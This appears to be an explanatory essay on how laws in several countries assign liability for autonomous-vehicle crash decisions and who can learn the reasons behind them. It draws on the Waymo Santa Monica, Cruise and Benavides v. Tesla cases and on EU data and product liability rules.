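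In the United States, the federal regulator NHTSA came closest to a policy on crash decisions in 2016. Its voluntary guidance asked companies to make ethical choices in software deliberately, and to develop the algorithms openly, with input from passengers and vulnerable road users, among others. NHTSA dropped these requests when it replaced the guidance a year later. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

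California issues permits that control which companies may run driverless cars and where. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 allows the police to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law makes the company answerable if its car runs a red light, but it doesn't regulate how much weight the car's software gives to each possible outcome when deciding whether to swerve.

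In July 2025, China's science ministry issued ethical guidance for research on driving automation. The guidance asks developers to put human life and safety first, but it is not binding. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, are firmer about who is responsible for a crash. If a car with a driver is at fault, the driver pays. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

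### One death under four laws

Suppose Anna owns an AV with a knob and gives herself a weight of 0.6. A pedestrian steps out. With the figures Contissa and colleagues used, swerving carries a 50 per cent risk for Anna, and driving on carries a 70 per cent risk for the pedestrian. The car drives on and kills the pedestrian, although with equal weights it would have swerved.

| Place | Who compensates the family first | What the setting could change |
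|---|---|---|
| Germany | Anna, as holder, through her insurer | The manufacturer broke the Mercedes rule by offering the setting, and Anna may face a claim based on fault |
| Britain | Anna's insurer | The insurer could try to recover from the manufacturer, and the regulator could act against the authorised company |
| United States | Whoever the family can successfully sue under state law | The family could use it as evidence of Anna's negligence or of a defective design |
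| Shenzhen | Anna, as driver or owner | Anna could claim against the manufacturer if a court treated the setting as a defect |

In three of the four places, Anna or her insurer pays first, although the manufacturer built the setting. This is less unfair than it looks, because the rules are meant to get money to the family quickly and leave the dispute over blame for later. The manufacturer would probably lose that dispute in Germany, where selling the setting was illegal. Lin made the same point about the adjustable dial before any of these laws existed.

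Criminal responsibility is harder to predict. In Germany, Anna might plead necessity, but she was in no danger when she turned the knob. In Britain, she might rely on the immunity of a user-in-charge. A prosecutor could reply that her offence lay in choosing the setting, not in how the car drove, and a court would have to decide whether the immunity covers that choice.

If Anna had been a robotaxi passenger who picked the setting on her phone, the company would be the holder in Germany and the licensed operator in Britain. Anna would have neither role, even though her choice contributed to a death, because none of these laws was written with such a passenger in mind.

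If the car had estimated the pedestrian's risk at 40 per cent, it would have driven on even with equal weights. Anna's setting would have been just as selfish and the manufacturer's knob just as illegal in Germany, but neither would have changed the outcome for the pedestrian. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without the numbers the car calculated.

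## Who gets to see the reasons after a crash

In Anna's case, the data that shows whether her setting led to a death would be in the car's memory and probably on the manufacturer's servers. Regulators can demand this data, and courts can order a company to hand it over. A pedestrian's family usually starts with a police report and whatever the company has chosen to publish.

### What the recorders keep

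An event data recorder saves a few seconds of driving data when a car crashes. US law doesn't require one, though most new cars have one. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. Some AVs must also keep other records.

| Record | What it holds | What period or event it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Speed, braking, throttle, seat belts, airbags | 5 seconds before the crash, or 20 in future cars | The owner or lessee; others generally need consent or a court order |
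| EU event data recorder | Speed, braking, state of the safety systems | 5 seconds before the crash | National authorities, without names, for accident research |
| German log for cars that hand back control | Time and place of each change between person and system | Kept for six months, or three years after an accident | Authorities, and people with a legal claim from the accident |
| German record for driverless cars | Position, speed, acceleration, software version, commands from outside | Accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, among other events | Authorities, and people with a legal claim from the accident |
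| Californian record for AVs | Data from the car's sensors | 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | The provision gives injured people no right to see it |

In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 governs access to the data and treats it as the property of the car's owner or lessee. This protects motorists' privacy, but a robotaxi usually belongs to the company, so the Act also restricts access by a person the robotaxi hit.

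An event data recorder may also fail to record the crash. It typically saves its data when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Hitting a 75 kg adult at 50 km/h slows a two-tonne car by less than 2 km/h. Some recorders also save data when a pedestrian protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet, is triggered, but a car without such a device could kill a pedestrian without saving any data.

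Even a complete log of speed, braking and steering does not show why the car took its path. In the brake-or-swerve example, a bias towards the passenger would produce the same log as a slightly lower estimate of the danger to the pedestrian. To tell these two causes apart, an investigator needs the paths the planner compared and the numbers it gave them, and none of the records in the table has to include those. The Californian sensor data come closest, because someone with the right version of the software could use them to run the decision again.

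### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, then turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and ran across the road, between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

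Five days later, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters a great deal to the child, since a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. But both impact speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB has confirmed only the initial 17 mph and has not yet published an impact speed.

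Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that the comparison starts too late. The comparison resembles a model Waymo (2022) tested, in which an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes in simulated conflicts. Such a model measures how well a driver reacts once the child is visible. Koopman thinks a careful driver would already have slowed down among parked cars and children at drop-off time or, as he told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), taken another route.

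Waymo's own figures partly support this objection. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car going just under 16 mph in the same distance. At 15 mph, the Waymo car would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard from the same point. This is only a rough check, because the published speeds are rounded and a slower car would have encountered the child at a different moment. Still, 15 mph was the limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet, or 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, before the point of impact. The useful explanation would therefore be why the car was going 17 mph, and Waymo's post doesn't give one.

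Two federal agencies are investigating the crash. The NTSB is trying to establish the probable cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the other investigation, to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school, including whether it kept to speed limits. The agencies still describe the scene differently. NHTSA refers to several double-parked vehicles, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. A careful driver might be more likely to expect children to climb out of double-parked vehicles than out of cars in a queue.

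NHTSA also sent Waymo a list of 12 requests, some of which come close to what a family would want to know. It asked for video of the 30 seconds before impact, shown alongside the paths the car was planning and its predictions of where other people would go. It also asked how the cars recognise school zones and children, and for a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the collision. NHTSA did not specifically ask for rejected paths or the weight given to a pedestrian's risk, although one request covers any other elements that "influenced the ADS [automated driving system] decision-making".

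Waymo replied, but the text of its reply in NHTSA's public file contains only the agency's questions, with no answers and no reason for their absence. Most likely, Waymo asked NHTSA to keep the answers out of the file as confidential business information, which companies are allowed to do. The public can't learn from this document why the car was going 17 mph, though NHTSA may know by now.

Waymo disclosed the crash promptly. It contacted NHTSA the same day, and a spokesperson told Semafor (*Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident*, 2026) that it had also given the details to a local journalist that day. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol met the company and reviewed the crash, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. But the account Waymo volunteered was about how quickly the car reacted,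 which is the part that reflects well on the company. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she came into view.

The NTSB has footage from the school's own camera, so it does not depend entirely on Waymo for video. In November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting an outcome.

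### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

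The reason for the second movement is unusually clear. After a collision, the car's software estimated how serious it was and chose a way of stopping, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024), and tried to get the car out of traffic. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the software had also got the woman's location and the car's own position wrong. The car had detected her and correctly labelled her a pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, but it did not detect that she was underneath it after the collision.

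Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible rule, and nobody at Cruise had decided that clearing a lane mattered more than a person's life. The woman can still use the explanation to contest, for example, why a car that had just hit a pedestrian could move before somebody had checked where she was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported Exponent's view that a human driver would have done better.

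Exponent could reconstruct the decision because its engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the car's perception, predictions and planned motion frame by frame. Few others had that chance. The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Cruise had the car back at its premises by 1:30 the next morning.

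This detail comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The firm interviewed 88 people and established who knew what:

- Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters which said that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They didn't yet know that this was false.
- At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees had been told.
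- In those briefings, staff meant to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it speak for itself. In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud.
- Journalists saw a shorter video that ended just before the Cruise car hit her. Cruise did not correct its public account after it learned the truth.

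NHTSA received the full video the same day. But the written report that Cruise had to file within a day left out the dragging, and so did the one it filed ten days after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors later gave up on robotaxis, partly because of the affair.

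Cruise published Exponent's analysis with large parts blacked out. The published version shows that Exponent reviewed the company's justification for where its cars may pull over, but the passage that follows is redacted. The law professor Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise had even hidden the number of cameras on the car, and asked what it could possibly gain from that.

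### The missing file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the Tesla was not an AV and McGee was supposed to be watching the road. The case matters here because of what the family had to do to get the car's data.

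Tesla said it could not find the data the car had recorded around the crash. According to a Washington Post investigation from August 2025, an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces from the car's computer showing that the car had sent a file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later acknowledged having the data and denied hiding it on purpose. A family without the money for a forensic expert would probably never have learned that the file existed.

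That August, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

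The appeal of the verdict is still open more than seven years after the crash. The plaintiffs argue that the name "Autopilot" misled McGee and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, September 2026). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, November 2026).

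A lawsuit in an American court can force a company to reveal much more than a regulator will publish, because each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's engineers under oath. But judges often keep technical documents under seal, and most claims settle before trial. A plaintiff who settles may learn why the car acted as it did but have to keep that secret.

### What US crash reports leave out

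Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports. They are more informative than most countries' records. Outsiders can use them to calculate crash rates, as the Waymo study did, but they are less useful for finding out why a car acted as it did.

One of them describes what looks like a real crash decision. At 10:07 p.m. one day in September 2026, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes at high speed and drove toward a Waymo car against the direction of traffic. The Waymo car "began to slow to yield". The SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the narrative, with the day and the street names blanked out. The narrative leaves out whether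 the car evaluated steering away, what else it might have hit if it had steered away, and whose risk its response was meant to reduce.

Companies may mark parts of a report as confidential. A Waymo report on a collision with a scooter rider in Phoenix carries the notice "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION", according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), although most of its account of the collision is still readable.

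NHTSA asks companies for reasons in its investigations. In 2024 it asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation the agency was examining. But the public may not see the answers. NHTSA also sent Tesla 21 questions about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab, and *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information.

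In January 2022, Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department to stop it from releasing crash data and other safety information that the company considered trade secrets, according to The Verge Today. A judge sided with Waymo the following month.

### Whether EU data and AI law reach a swerve

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

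In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice read the law more generously, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that sending them a formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the details to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person gets to see.

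When a car hits a pedestrian, its planner has not evaluated them as a particular person, the way a credit check does. It has processed data about a moving object of a certain size and speed. This may weaken the pedestrian's case, which might otherwise seem better than that of somebody who was refused a phone, because software made the decision alone and the effect on the pedestrian could hardly be more significant. Camera images that could identify the pedestrian are probably personal data, too.

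Another problem is that the law allows automated decisions of this kind only if the person has explicitly agreed, a contract with them requires it, or a specific law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A pedestrian has not agreed to the decision or signed a contract, so if the rule covered swerving, AVs would be unlawful wherever no such law existed. A court would probably be reluctant to draw that conclusion from rules that give online credit applications and recruitment as examples.

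The ordinary right of access to one's personal data is more promising. An injured person could ask the company for a copy of the footage in which they appear, whether or not the swerve counts as an automated decision. The company might object that the footage shows other people or reveals trade secrets. Even if the request succeeded, the footage would show the crash but not explain why the car swerved.

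The EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation, but it does not cover vehicles. The right applies to a list of high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits. The Act also exempts vehicles from nearly all of its direct requirements, because the EU regulates them through type approval. When the Commission writes future vehicle rules, it has to take into account some of the Act's standards, including those on record-keeping and transparency, but not the right to explanation.

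### The new product liability rules

In Europe, the strongest way to find out the reasons for a vehicle's crash decision is to claim damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets anyone injured by a defective product claim against its manufacturer, even if they didn't buy it. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier.

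A claimant who has shown enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require it in a form that is easy to understand, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them. Judges must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
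- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

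Suppose the pedestrian in the brake-or-swerve example brings a claim in Germany in 2028. Dashcam footage shows an empty space the car could have used, which might make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the disclosed documents show that the software gave its passenger double weight, the car may have broken the EU ban on putting passengers first, and the court would then presume it was defective. If the company hands over a learned model that nobody can interpret, the pedestrian can argue that proof is excessively difficult.

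The company can also refuse to disclose. The court then presumes a defect and the company will probably have to pay, but the directive doesn't make it reveal anything after that, so a manufacturer with an embarrassing reason might prefer to pay. A claim may never get that far, because a German victim can collect more quickly from the holder's insurer without proving any defect. Only the insurer then has a financial motive to ask the manufacturer what happened.

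The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so today's cars stay under the 1985 rules unless a later software update substantially changes the car. Member states must also pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely on the directive directly against a manufacturer, because directives bind only states. A judge could only interpret existing national law in the claimant's favour as far as its wording allows.

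### The case for secrecy

Carmakers have respectable reasons for withholding some of this information. A planner is expensive to develop, and a competitor could learn a lot from records of how it handles difficult situations. Someone who knew exactly how readily a robotaxi yields could also force it to stop, and an attacker could use a detailed account of what its sensors miss.

Disclosure can also mislead. People who watch a video of a crash know how it ends, so the danger looks more obvious than it was. If a company revealed that its planner had scored swerving at 0.07 and braking at 0.08, a newspaper could report that the car had "calculated" whom to hurt, although a small error in one estimate would have reversed the order. Engineers who expect to see their internal messages in court may also write fewer of them, which would make the next fault harder to find. The people in the footage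 also have an interest in how much of it is shown. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to cut the video short partly to spare the woman and the public the sight of her injuries.

These reasons justify much less secrecy than companies practise. Anyone can count the cameras on a car by walking around it. A rule about whose safety counts for more isn't much of an invention either, and if a company considers it a competitive advantage, the public has good reason to want to see it. The risk of misuse applies far more to how the car detects things than to how it divides danger between a passenger and a pedestrian. If details could mislead the public, companies can add context, and they weaken this objection when they publish the favourable details themselves. Waymo, for example, released the two speeds that made its car look good but withheld the video that would let others judge them.

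The Cruise affair also suggests that secrecy can harm a company. California suspended Cruise's permit largely because of what the company had not told officials, and Cruise could have described the crash accurately on the first morning without revealing anything about its technology.

A company can meet an injured person's claim to an answer without publishing everything. The child in Santa Monica and her parents might reasonably want to know why Waymo's car was doing 17 mph beside a line of cars at a school, and whether the company thinks that was right, but they do not need its source code.

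### Investigators who can see everything

The usual proposal for reconciling these interests is to have an independent investigator review all the data and publish the conclusions. Aviation has worked this way for decades. The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings after a crash and may publish a transcript, but not the audio. It could similarly publish the reason for a car's decision without publishing the car's software.

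The NTSB investigates only a handful of road crashes a year. It relies on the companies involved for technical help and makes them parties to the investigation. In the Santa Monica case, the parties are the police and Waymo, but not the child's family. US law also prevents the family from using the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages. This keeps the board out of disputes about blame, which encourages companies to be frank with it, but the family has to prove the same facts again.

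Britain has chosen a similar model. Its Automated Vehicles Act provides for government inspectors who investigate AV incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. Germany instead lets people with a legal claim demand the stored data directly from the car's holder. That is a stronger right, but the required data do not include the planner's reasons, so the holder can comply fully without explaining why the car acted as it did.

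Investigators also need a record of the vehicle's decision. In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a standard recorder that would store a robot's internal decisions along with its movements. For an AV with a readable planner, the recorder would have to keep the few best paths, the expected harm to each person on each path, and the weights. This is little data compared with a second of video. A learned model may have no such numbers to store, so the recorder would have to save whatever investigators need to rerun the decision.

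An investigator with these records could give the injured person a one-page statement of what the car detected, which options it compared, why it rejected the others and who at the company approved the rule. An investigator who couldn't establish the reason could say so in the statement. The company's competitors would learn almost nothing from the statement.
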